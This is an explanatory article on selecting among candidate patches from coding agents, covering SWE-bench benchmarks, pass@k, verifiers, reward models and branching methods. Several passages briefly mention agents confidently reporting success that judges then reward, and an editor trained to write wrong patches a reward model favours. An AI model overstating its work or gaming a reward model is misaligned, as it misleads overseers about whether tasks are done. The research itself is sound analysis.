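# Test-time scaling for coding agents: choosing among candidate patches with generated tests, LLM judges and reward models

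## Coding agents, patches and how their success is measured

Test-time scaling means spending more computation while a model is working on a task, rather than during training. In software engineering, this often means running a coding agent several times on the same problem and then choosing which answer to keep. A coding agent is a large language model together with a scaffold, the surrounding program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) assigns reasoning and code writing to the model, and the workflow and the running of tools to the scaffold. An agent may have only a few tools, such as the command line, file editor and search tool used in *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025).

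The task in most of this research is issue resolution. An issue is a report, usually on the code-hosting site GitHub, that something in a program is broken or missing. The agent receives the issue's text and a copy of the code, and must return a change that resolves the issue.

### One issue, from report to grade

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes a short example. A user of sympy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The report contains little more than the failing call and Python's error message, indicating that the code had read the variable `kern` before giving it a value.

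An agent with this issue in hand would typically search the repository for `kernS`, open the file that defines it and run the reported call to see the crash. It would then look for the path through the function on which `kern` never receives a value, edit a few lines and run the call again. At every turn the model issues an action and the scaffold returns an observation, such as the contents of a file or an error message. When the model considers the work finished, it submits a patch, or diff: a text that lists the lines to remove and the lines to add. Patches can be tiny. One fix for the web framework Django, which OpenAI reprinted in a later article, stops usernames from ending in an invisible line break. It makes the same small change in two places:

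```diff
-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

To grade a patch, an evaluation program applies it to the code and runs two groups of tests that the agent never saw. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass after the maintainers' fix. For the sympy bug, the fail-to-pass test checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`. The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the maintainers' fix, so they detect patches that break something that used to work. A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both groups. Papers in this field nearly always use "correct" in this narrow sense, although the grading tests can themselves be wrong.

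### The benchmarks

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced this format. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each change, and dropped every case in which no test went from failing to passing or the code would not install or run. This left 2,294 tasks. The average issue is 195 words long, and the average codebase has 438,000 lines. The human fix changes only about 33 of those lines, so much of the work is finding where to make the change. Claude 2, the best model in the original evaluation, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

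Some of those tasks were unfair because the issue text was vague or the tests required unstated details. OpenAI therefore had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of them, three to a task, and discarded a task if any of the three found a serious fault. It then drew 500 Python issues from the remaining tasks to form SWE-bench Verified. The developers estimated that 196 of these would take less than fifteen minutes to fix and only 45 would take more than an hour, so a score on Verified mostly measures success at small repairs. Much of the published work on choosing among patches reports results on this set. However, it has lost much of its value as a measure of the strongest models, as OpenAI argued in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

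Two other benchmarks come up often. SWE-bench Pro (Deng, Da and colleagues, *SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025) has 1,865 longer tasks, 731 of them public, from 41 repositories, and uses the same two kinds of grading test. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes Terminal-Bench, which has 89 command-line tasks in containers, such as compiling code or configuring a system, each with its own test suite. Scores go out of date quickly. The best model Deng and colleagues tried resolved 43.6% of the public Pro tasks, while Jiang and colleagues cite 80.3% for agents built on Claude Fable 5.

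### Several attempts at the same task

An attempt is one complete run of the agent on one task, from reading the issue to submitting a patch. Papers also call it a rollout or a sample, although a sample from a language model is usually a single reply. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) counts a whole multi-turn exchange as one sample. The record of an attempt is its trajectory, which *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) writes as an alternating sequence of observations and actions. The successful trajectories collected for training in that paper averaged roughly 19 turns.

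Attempts differ because the model's output is partly random. The model and scaffold together are called the generator, and each attempt yields one candidate patch. The system must then choose among the candidates without access to the grading tests. Anything that scores, accepts or rejects candidates under that condition is called a verifier.

The table below uses invented data for four tasks with three attempts each. Each cell shows whether the attempt passed the hidden tests, followed by a verifier's score between 0 and 1. The system choosing which patch to submit has access only to the scores.

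| Task | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Patch with the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct, 0.9 | correct, 0.7 | wrong, 0.4 | correct |
| B | wrong, 0.8 | correct, 0.4 | wrong, 0.3 | wrong |
| C | wrong, 0.2 | wrong, 0.7 | correct, 0.8 | correct |
| D | wrong, 0.6 | wrong, 0.4 | wrong, 0.1 | wrong |

The resolve rate is the share of tasks whose submitted patch passes the grading tests. It is usually called pass@1 when each task gets one attempt. Here a single round of attempts would have resolved 25%, 50% or 25% of the tasks, depending on the column, for an average of 33%. Picking one of the three candidates at random would give the same expected rate, so this is the baseline that any selection method has to beat.

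Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of tasks for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Three of the four tasks (A, B and C) have a correct attempt, so pass@3 is 75%. Selecting with access to the hidden verdicts, which papers call oracle selection, would reach exactly this score, but no deployable system does. When researchers have N attempts on a task, c of them correct, they estimate pass@k for a smaller k as the probability that a random draw of k attempts includes a correct one. Brown and colleagues calculate this as 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. For k = 2, the four tasks give 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 0, which average to 58%.

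Best@k is the resolve rate when a verifier picks one of k candidates. Choosing the highest-scoring patch succeeds on A and C, so best@3 is 50%. It fails on B because a wrong patch scored higher than a correct one. On D, no verifier could have helped. Best@k is most informative when reported with the random floor and the coverage. Here, the verifier's gain over the random floor is 17 of the 42 percentage points between the two, or 40%. *CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025) made ten attempts at each SWE-bench Verified issue. Random selection would have scored 45.8% and oracle selection 69.8%. The paper's own method scored 57.4%, a little under halfway between them.

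### Accepting and rejecting

Many verifiers output only yes or no, and a threshold converts a score into the same form. If the verifier in the table accepts every patch that scores above 0.5, it accepts three of the four correct patches, a true-accept rate of 75%, and three of the eight wrong ones, a false-accept rate of 37.5%. (Papers often call these the true and false positive rates.) Half of the six accepted patches are correct. If the system submitted a random accepted patch for each task, it would resolve 37.5% of the tasks on average, below the 50% it gets by ranking patches with the same scores. On task C, both a wrong and a correct patch pass the threshold, and a random choice between them ignores the correct one's higher score.

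False acceptance also limits what further attempts can bring. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works out the case in which attempts at a task are independent and the system submits a random accepted candidate, or nothing if the verifier accepts none. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, τ the true-accept rate and f the false-accept rate. An attempt is then both correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). After N attempts the chance of submitting a correct patch is

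(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. It does not change with N, and it is the precision ceiling. The second factor is the chance that the verifier has accepted at least one candidate, which approaches 1 as N grows.

If 30% of attempts at a task succeed, and the verifier accepts 80% of correct patches and 20% of wrong ones, the ceiling on the chance of submitting a correct patch is 0.24 / 0.38, or 63%. Ten attempts bring coverage on this task to 97%, but the chance of submitting a correct patch is already at 63%, and more attempts won't raise it. The ceiling depends on the task as well as the verifier. If only 5% of attempts succeed, the same acceptance rates give a ceiling of about 17%, because there are many more wrong patches for each correct one.

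### More attempts, longer attempts, or a search inside one

Parallel scaling makes more attempts, while serial scaling makes each attempt longer, for instance by letting the agent run a test, read the result and revise its patch. Ehrlich and colleagues did both, with ten attempts per issue and a limit of eight iterations on each stage of an attempt. The advantage of a single long attempt is that there is no need to choose among patches. But the attempt ends when the model approves its patch, and they found that raising the limit does not help if the model has already approved a wrong one. Another independent attempt would start from scratch.

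Step-level search tries several continuations from a point partway through an attempt, estimates which partial state is most promising and carries on from there. Ehrlich and colleagues name SWE-search and CodeStory as systems that search a tree of such states, with a model estimating their value. Unlike parallel and serial scaling, step-level search requires a way to judge unfinished work.

### What a verifier can look at

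The most direct verifiers run code. They may use regression tests, which are existing tests that check whether a patch has broken behaviour that worked before. They may also use reproduction tests, usually written by a model, which should fail on the buggy code and pass once the issue is fixed. Running a test shows whether a patch passes it, but a flawed test can accept a wrong patch or reject a correct one. For the sympy bug, a reproduction test that only checks that `kernS` no longer crashes would accept a patch that makes it return the wrong expression.

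Other verifiers read the patch, the trajectory or both without running any code. Jain and colleagues call them execution-free, in contrast to execution-based verifiers. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to score or compare candidates. A trained verifier, also called an outcome reward model or critic, has learned from past attempts with known results to estimate the probability that a finished attempt is correct. On the sympy issue, either could detect that some path through the function still leaves `kern` without a value, but either could also favor the patch just because the agent reported that the fix works.

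Process reward models score the individual steps of an attempt. They also take the trajectory as input, but they can score it before the attempt ends. This lets them steer the agent away from the wrong file as well as rank its finished patches. Step-level search depends on these step scores.

### Origins

Selecting programs by running tests developed in competitive programming, where problems come with example inputs and outputs. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode generated very large numbers of programs and discarded those that failed the examples. Brown and colleagues note that its performance was still improving at a million samples per problem. CodeT, from the same year, had the language model write the tests as well as the programs instead of relying on ready-made examples.

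Repositories are a harder setting because issues seldom come with a test and the code takes work to run. Agentless (2024), which follows a fixed sequence of steps instead of letting an agent choose them, brought test-based selection to GitHub issues. Jain and colleagues report that it first chose among its patches by majority vote and that version 1.5 began using reproduction and regression tests.

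Trained verifiers came from mathematics, where Cobbe and colleagues had used them on word problems in 2021. In December 2024 Pan and colleagues applied the idea to whole trajectories of coding agents. They ran agents on 2,438 Python tasks with working test suites, labelled attempts as successes or failures by the test results, and fine-tuned a model to tell the two apart. On SWE-bench Verified, their own fine-tuned agent resolved 20.6% of tasks with one attempt and 32.0% when the verifier chose among sixteen. Coverage, the share of tasks that at least one of the sixteen attempts resolved, was 42.8%.

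## Estimating how much selection can add

Pan and colleagues' verifier captured only about half of the gain possible with perfect selection. More attempts would raise coverage further, but their effect on the resolve rate depends on how often the verifier accepts wrong patches and how difficulty varies across tasks. A developer can measure both on a small sample to estimate the gain from selection before building the full system.

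### Coverage rises while the resolve rate flattens

In 2024 Brown and colleagues measured coverage over very large numbers of attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench in which each fix touches a single file, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The models are now old, but later work still uses the curve they fitted. For most models and benchmarks,

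−log(coverage after k attempts) ≈ A × k^(−b),

where A and b depend on the model and the benchmark. Each doubling of k therefore shrinks the left-hand side by the same factor. A curve drawn through the two SWE-bench Lite figures has b ≈ 0.21 and predicts 27% coverage at five attempts. The paper reports 29.6%.

A power law is surprising here, because coverage on any single task approaches 100% much faster. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the slower overall curve to the hardest tasks. A few attempts are enough for tasks with moderate solve rates, and after that nearly all gains come from tasks on which perhaps one attempt in a hundred or a thousand succeeds. They proved that average coverage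 follows a power law with exponent b when the density of solve rates near zero behaves like p^(b−1), and that under mild conditions no other behaviour near zero produces a power law. With b around 0.2, the density rises steeply as the solve rate approaches zero. Their data came from mathematics problems and from attempts to make models produce forbidden output, so the evidence for coding agents is thinner.

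The accuracy of the submitted answer improves much less than coverage. Brown and colleagues also used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to sample up to 10,000 solutions to each of 128 mathematics problems from MATH. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They tried three ways to choose an answer: a majority vote, the top score from a reward model, and a vote weighted by those scores. The largest improvement from any of these was from 40.50% to 41.41%. A correct answer that appears once in a thousand samples cannot win a vote, but that doesn't explain the reward model's failure. The correct solutions were probably not just lucky guesses, so a better verifier would have had valid reasoning to detect. When Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions to a set of easier problems, they found valid reasoning in over 90% of them.

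Coding agents show the same flattening within a handful of attempts. Han, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LatentSift*, ran the open coding model DeepSWE-Preview sixteen times on each SWE-bench Verified task and selected patches with the combination of tests and trained verifier published for that model. The resolve rate was 54.0% when choosing among four attempts, 57.1% among eight, 58.4% among twelve and 59.3% among sixteen. The verifier strongly affects where the curve levels off. *SWE-World* (2026) compared three verifiers on the same attempts, so coverage was identical for all three. A single attempt resolved 55.0% of tasks. With eight attempts to choose from, one verifier reached 68.2% and the other two reached 59.4% and 59.6%.

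### Deriving the ceiling

Iyengar's formula for the chance of submitting a correct patch, (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), has a short derivation. Here a = τp is the chance that an attempt is correct and the verifier accepts it, and s = τp + f(1 − p) is the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt, whether or not it is correct, with p, τ and f defined as before.

Choosing a random patch from those the verifier accepts is equivalent to shuffling the N patches and submitting the first one it accepts. For the patch in position i to be that one, and correct, the verifier must reject the i − 1 patches before it, which has probability (1 − s)^(i−1), and then accept a correct patch, which has probability a. Adding up the positions gives

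a × [1 + (1 − s) + … + (1 − s)^(N−1)] = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The derivation treats attempts at a task as independent, with the same p, τ and f each time, and counts submitting nothing as a failure. Real attempts may not be independent. If a misleading issue leads five attempts to produce the same wrong patch, a verifier that accepts one will probably accept all five. Iyengar warns that such near-duplicates may bias the forecast, especially when N is large.

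Suppose p is 0.4 and the verifier accepts 90% of correct patches. The table gives the chance of submitting a correct patch at two false-accept rates.

| Attempts | Coverage | Success with f = 0.3 | Success with f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 64% | 53% | 57% |
| 4 | 87% | 64% | 76% |
| 8 | 98% | 67% | 85% |
| No limit | 100% | 67% | 86% |

With a single attempt, the verifier lowers the resolve rate because it rejects a tenth of the correct patches and there are no other patches to choose from. Iyengar found a larger loss with real single attempts on SWE-bench Verified, where requiring a score of at least 0.5 from one model-based verifier lowered the resolve rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

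The ceiling follows from the odds that an accepted patch is correct, which equal the odds that any attempt is correct, p / (1 − p), multiplied by τ / f. At p = 0.4, a verifier with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.3 triples the odds from 2:3 to 2:1, which is the 67% in the table. A verifier with τ = 0.45 and f = 0.15 has the same ceiling because the ratio is the same, but it needs more attempts to approach it and reaches only 48% after four. A stricter threshold therefore helps if it cuts false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones and there are enough attempts to make up for the correct patches it rejects.

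False acceptance may hardly matter when N is small. Iyengar proved that it lowers success by at most N × f × (1 − p), compared with a verifier that has the same true-accept rate but never accepts a wrong patch. With four attempts and a false-accept rate of 1%, the loss is under four percentage points.

### Averages hide the hard tasks

So far every task has had the same solve rate. Now suppose that p = 0.8 for half the tasks and 0.05 for the other half, with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.3 throughout. The ceiling is 92% on the easy half and 14% on the hard half, for an average of 53%. A random choice succeeds 42.5% of the time, so selection can add at most about 10.5 points. Putting the mean solve rate, 0.425, into the formula gives a ceiling of 69%, which overstates the maximum gain as about 26.5 points.

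This error always overstates the ceiling if the verifier accepts correct patches more often than wrong ones. The ceiling rises steeply with p when p is small and more slowly as p grows, so tasks above the average gain less than tasks below it lose. Coverage has the same shape. In an example from Iyengar, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved MATH problems 27% of the time on average, which would imply 96% coverage after ten attempts if all the problems were equally hard. Measured coverage was only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

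The verifier's error rates also vary between tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found that a model-based verifier was more lenient on easy issues. Giving each task its own τ and f, instead of one pair for the whole benchmark, cut the average forecasting error from 5.4 percentage points to 2.7.

### Submitting the patch with the top score

Many systems rank patches by score and submit the top one. They need no threshold and always submit something, but the formula above no longer applies. As N grows, the highest score moves towards the top of the verifier's range. Iyengar proved that the success rate then approaches the share of correct patches among those with the highest scores, provided that this share settles to a fixed value as scores near the top of the range.

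This share can differ greatly between verifiers with the same τ and f. Consider two hypothetical verifiers that sort patches into low, middle and top bands, again with p = 0.4. Each puts 90% of correct patches and 30% of wrong ones above the low band. Verifier A puts 10% of correct patches and 10% of wrong ones in the top band, while verifier B puts 30% of correct patches and 2% of wrong ones there. Each verifier picks a patch at random from the highest band that contains any.

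| Attempts | Random patch above the low band | Top score from A | Top score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 53% | 53% | 56% |
| 4 | 64% | 59% | 70% |
| 16 | 67% | 46% | 88% |
| No limit | 67% | 40% | 91% |

Verifier A helps when there are few attempts, because a patch from its middle band is usually correct. With sixteen attempts, at least one patch is likely to land in the top band, where most patches are wrong, and with more attempts accuracy falls back to that of a random choice. A could be a model that gives the top score to any attempt ending in a confident report of success.

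Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out the general case from the ROC curve, which plots the true-accept rate against the false-accept rate as the threshold changes. The limit for top-score selection is mp / (mp + 1 − p), where m is the slope of the curve at its strictest end. The slope is 1 for A and 15 for B, which gives the 40% and 91% in the table. Results with few attempts depend mostly on the lenient end of the curve. Dorner and colleagues therefore concluded that success with few attempts generally cannot predict success with many, and confirmed this on mathematics problems.

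With real scores, choosing the top-scoring candidate has sometimes beaten accept-or-reject rules and sometimes lost to them. In Iyengar's SWE-bench data, taking the top score beat the best of three fixed thresholds by 1.8 points with one attempt and 4.4 with sixteen, partly because it always submits a patch. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the answer with the top combined score from several verifiers was right about 43% of the time, while accepting answers on a single judge's verdict gave 46–49%.

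### When more attempts cannot replace a better model

The ceiling also matters when choosing between running a cheap model many times and running a stronger one once. Suppose the cheap model's accepted patches are correct 67% of the time, averaged over tasks, and the stronger model resolves 70% of tasks on its first attempt without a verifier. The cheap model can't catch up, however many attempts it makes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) made this argument and tested it on two sets of short Python exercises, using the exercises' original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to decide which programs were correct. Several weaker models had ceilings below GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy.

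The weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often because far more of their programs were wrong to begin with, even though their individual mistakes were easier to catch. On one of the same sets, Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A false-accept rate measured on one generator is therefore a poor predictor of the rate on another.

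The argument assumes that all the models share a fixed pass/fail verifier that never rejects a correct program, and that the system doesn't choose further among the programs that pass. Changing the verifier can reverse the conclusion. In the earlier example with p = 0.4, cutting f from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the ceiling from 67% to 86%, and four attempts give 76%, more than the stronger model's 70%. Brown and colleagues found a cheaper model doing better in practice. Five attempts by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite, against 24.0% for one attempt by GPT-4o and 26.7% for one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the cost. But they scored the five attempts by coverage, so the comparison assumes perfect selection.

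Stroebl and colleagues also found that programs accepted on later attempts are less likely to be correct. In their model of Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, with a solve rate of 0.87, and the rest are hard, with a solve rate of 0.13. The verifier accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Of the programs accepted on the first attempt, 84% are correct. If the verifier rejects the first program, the task is probably hard, so the share of accepted programs that are correct falls to 58% on the second attempt and 42% on the third. This matters most when a wrong patch does more harm than no patch.

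### Running a pilot

A pilot consists of several attempts at each task in a set whose grading tests are trustworthy. Iyengar typically uses 8 to 64 attempts per task for short problems, but tested forecasts on SWE-bench from only two to six. The pilot should use the same generator as the finished system. When Iyengar forecast coverage from small pilots made up of the oldest of 175 systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified, every method gave estimates that were far too low. Running the grading tests more than once is also worthwhile, because Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite tasks had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same patch.

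Even without a verifier, these labels can be used to calculate the most that selection could add, which is the gap between the average solve rate and coverage. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), with sixteen attempts per SWE-bench Verified task, the gap was 28.8 points for one generator (22.6% for random choice and 51.4% coverage) and 26 points for another (39.6% and 65.6%). If the gap is only two or three points, improving the generator is probably a better use of time.

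The next step is to run a rough version of the verifier, such as a prompted judge, on the stored patches and count how many correct and wrong ones it accepts on each task. These counts will be noisy. A task with a 5% solve rate has a 74% chance of producing no correct patch in six attempts, in which case a naive estimate would put its solve rate at zero. Iyengar deals with this by fitting a distribution to the solve rates of all the pilot tasks and pulling each task's estimate towards it. The verifier's error rates can be estimated in much the same way.

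The forecast is then the average of the success formula over all tasks. For the mixture of easy and hard tasks above, a random choice scores 42.5% and coverage with four attempts is 59%. A verifier with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.3 should reach 51%. Cutting f to 0.1 would raise that to 56%, a gain of about four points before rounding, and the developer can decide whether that justifies the work.

For a verifier that ranks patches, it is simpler to resample the pilot by repeatedly drawing N of the stored attempts for each task, submitting the one with the top score and looking up its label. Han and colleagues averaged 200 such draws. The gain depends on how well the scores separate correct from wrong patches for the same task. In Iyengar's SWE-bench data, a correct patch outscored a wrong one 79% of the time when the two could come from different tasks, but only 75% of the time within a task, partly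 because easier issues got higher scores overall. N can't exceed the number of attempts per task in the pilot, and the results of Dorner and colleagues are a reason not to extend the curve to larger N by eye.

A pilot of ordinary size can show large differences but not small ones. With 100 tasks, the standard error of a resolve rate near 50% can be as high as five points, however many attempts each task gets. Choosing the best-looking N from a curve adds more error, because some points will look good by chance. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, calculated how many answers it would take to limit this error for 100 multiple-choice questions with up to 64 samples each. Drawing the curve takes 6,400 answers. Guaranteeing that every point is accurate to within about three percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 192,000 by a standard method, and their own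 method needed 79,133. Few teams could afford that many runs of a coding agent.

Checking the choice on tasks that weren't used to make it takes far fewer resources. Iyengar did this on SWE-bench Verified, using half the tasks to choose an acceptance threshold for each number of attempts and the other half to score it. On average, the chosen thresholds scored within 0.33 points of the best thresholds in hindsight, while a fixed threshold of 0.5 lost 2.6 points.

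## Generating a useful set of candidate patches

The gap that a pilot measures between the average solve rate and coverage depends on how the system generates its candidates. Choosing among ten candidates doesn't help if they are all the same patch or all wrong. A developer can influence both the variety of the candidates and the share that are correct.

### Sampling temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. The temperature setting controls how evenly the probability is spread across possible tokens. If one token is four times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is 16 times as likely at 0.5 and about 1,000 times as likely at 0.2. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

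Higher temperatures produce more varied attempts but also more mistakes, and an agent that takes forty steps has many chances to make one. The best setting depends on the model. Ding and Zhang (2026) used 0.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro but 0.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and Devstral Small 2 in *SWE-Replay*, because those values had worked best in their experience. Attempts can still diverge at a low temperature, since one different command early on changes what the model reads afterwards.

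Rewording the prompt seems to be a poor substitute for using different models. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems in five programming languages with three prompting strategies. The prompting strategy had a negligible effect on whether programs failed together, while the choice of model had the largest effect.

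### One model or several

Programs from different models failed together less often than programs from the same model, but they still often failed on the same inputs. A majority vote among them gained less than half of what it could have if the failures had been independent, and no combination of models beat the best single one. In *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025), which used ten models from five families, ensembles with a selection rule based on diversity did outperform individual models. The difference in selection rules may explain much of the disagreement, because a majority vote discards a correct program that only one model can write.

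Some issues are too hard for nearly every system. Iyengar found 26 issues among the 500 in SWE-bench Verified that none of 175 submitted systems had resolved, and 67 that fewer than 5% of the systems had resolved. Models also tend to struggle with the same math problems. On 128 MATH problems, the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80, and there were 38 problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time.

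Forecasts that ignore this correlation and assume models fail independently tend to overstate the gain from mixing two models. Across MATH and CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, these forecasts were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points and overstated the gain by up to about 7. For the two models above, the predicted gain on MATH was 5 points, but the actual gain was 1.6.

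Iyengar also worked out when a second model helps, assuming a perfect verifier. Giving some of model A's N attempts to model B raises coverage only if B does better than A on the tasks that A would probably still fail after all N. B's average solve rate can therefore be misleading. Suppose A solves half of the tasks (type X) 50% of the time and the other half (type Y) 5% of the time. If B solves type X 5% of the time and type Y 30% of the time, it could raise coverage. If B's two rates were swapped, its average would be the same, but it could not raise coverage because it would be no better than A on type Y.

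| Eight attempts | Coverage, type X | Coverage, type Y | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from A | 99.6% | 33.7% | 66.6% |
| Four from A, four from B, different weak spots | 94.9% | 80.4% | 87.7% |
| Four from A, four from B, same weak spot | 98.5% | 33.7% | 66.1% |

A smaller model from the same family is often like the B in the last row. *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran several models sixteen times on each SWE-bench Verified task. Of the 500 tasks, Gemini 3 Flash solved only 10 that Gemini 3.1 Pro never solved, so adding all of Flash's attempts to Pro's would raise coverage by two percentage points.

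Using different agents can also add variety. In *PatchIsland* (2026), on repairing security vulnerabilities, most agents had stopped finding new fixes after about five runs, and an ensemble of diverse agents repaired up to 87 vulnerabilities. Five runs are weak evidence of a plateau, though, and one agent found another fix on its fifth run.

Dividing the budget equally among the available models is risky. On CodeContests, with the problems' public tests as the verifier, Iyengar found that an equal split scored 2.3 points below the best allocation in hindsight. Using only the strongest model scored 0.9 points below it, and an allocation planned from a pilot scored 0.6 points below it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Candidates from several models are also harder to score together. With 16 of 19 reward models, wrong mathematics answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama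 model passed a fixed threshold more often than those from an 8-billion-parameter one. The pattern disappeared when Iyengar set a separate threshold for each generator.

### Branching from an earlier attempt

An agent may spend twenty steps finding the right part of the code and then make a mistake in the edit. A fresh attempt pays for the search again. Ding and Zhang's system, SWE-Replay, stores every attempt and resumes some of them partway through:

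1. The first attempt starts from scratch. Before each later one, the system flips a coin to decide whether to start afresh or branch from a stored attempt.
2. If it branches, it ignores stored attempts whose final patches broke regression tests.
3. It groups the steps of the remaining attempts by which files the agent had explored before each step. It then draws a group with probability proportional to e^(1/v), where v is the number of steps in the group. This favours rarely visited parts of the code, but only mildly: no group is more than 2.7 times as likely as another.
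4. Within the group, it draws a step with probability proportional to e^l, where l is the number of paragraphs of reasoning the model wrote there. This preference is much stronger. Five extra paragraphs make a step about 150 times as likely.
5. It restores the code to its state before that step, usually by applying a stored diff. If the agent had changed anything outside the repository, for instance by installing a package, the system repeats the earlier commands instead.
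6. The model writes a new step to replace the old one and continues until it has a finished patch. The new attempt joins the archive.

After ten attempts, the system drops the patches that break regression tests and takes a majority vote among the rest.

The paper's headline figures, costs up to 17.4% lower and performance up to 3.8% better, come from different models. The 3.8% is a relative gain with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 58.0% to 60.2%, or by eleven tasks. The 17.4% saving was with Gemini 3 Pro, whose cost per task fell from $2.88 to $2.38 while its resolve rate rose from 75.4% to 75.6%, or by one task. The saving is the firmer result because costs fell by at least 11% in all five combinations of model and scaffold. On SWE-bench Pro, with five attempts per task, the saving was only 3.1% and the resolve rate barely changed. On SWE-bench Multilingual,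 which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages, the resolve rate rose from 31% to 38%.

Branching could help by finding solutions that fresh attempts miss. Ding and Zhang found that their agents visited rarely explored files more often. In one example, the issue pointed to `message.py`, but the correct fix was in `utils.py`. Fresh attempts kept editing the wrong file, and a branched attempt found the right one. Their mathematical argument is for a different benefit: more correct patches on tasks already solved, which helps a majority vote. They assume that branching from a correct attempt always gives another correct patch, and that branching from a wrong one almost never does. Under those assumptions, branching also slightly lowers coverage because fewer attempts start afresh. The reported resolve rates are measured after selection, so they don't show how much of the gain came from finding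 new solutions and how much from adding correct patches to tasks already solved.

Little evidence supports the detailed rules in steps 3 and 4. On a subset of 50 tasks, the full method resolved 60% and branching from a random step resolved 56%, a difference of two tasks. Having an LLM judge score the steps resolved 54% and more than doubled the cost.

### Showing the model its earlier patches

A model can also start a new attempt from scratch with earlier attempts in its prompt. In a simple version from *Kimi-Dev* (2025), the model reads several candidate patches, summarises their differences and writes a new patch. It needed no special training for this, but some models do.

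*Satori-SWE* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) treats patch generation as a form of evolution. It uses a fixed pipeline rather than an agent. One model finds the relevant files, and another, the editor, writes patches without running any code. The editor first writes ten patches. A trained reward model picks the best five, and these go into the prompt for the next ten. The cycle repeats up to four times. The editor makes the changes itself because the random changes used in ordinary evolutionary algorithms would usually break a program.

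An editor trained with ordinary fine-tuning did not improve on the patches in its prompt, because its training examples contained no earlier patches. Zeng and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a new editor on examples that included both good and bad earlier patches, with the human fix as the target. This editor's patches improved over successive rounds, but only when the reward model selected the patches in its prompt. They then trained the editor with reinforcement learning, where the reward was the reward model's score for the new patch minus its score for an earlier one. After this training, the editor could improve on a random selection of its own patches, with no scoring between rounds.

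On SWE-bench Verified, the finished system resolved 35.8% of tasks with one greedy patch and 41.6% when the reward model and tests chose among fifty. An earlier 70-billion-parameter model needed 500 patches per task to reach 41.0%, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of evolution because the models and their training also differed. Training alone helped a great deal. In tests that supplied the correct files, a single greedy patch from the final editor beat the best of thirty from the version before reinforcement learning. The authors also proved that, under an idealised version of their method, the reward model's scores never fall from one round to the next, but higher scores don't guarantee correct patches. If the reward model favours a certain kind of wrong patch, the training teaches the editor to write it.

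### Starting again from summaries

An agent's full trajectory is too long and repetitive to paste into the next prompt. Kim and colleagues adapted Parallel-Distill-Refine, which replaces the trajectory with a summary. They run sixteen independent attempts and have the model summarise each one, including its main hypotheses, progress and failures. The same model then judges a tournament among the summaries and keeps four. Sixteen new attempts start in clean copies of the environment with those four summaries in the prompt, and another tournament picks the patch to submit.

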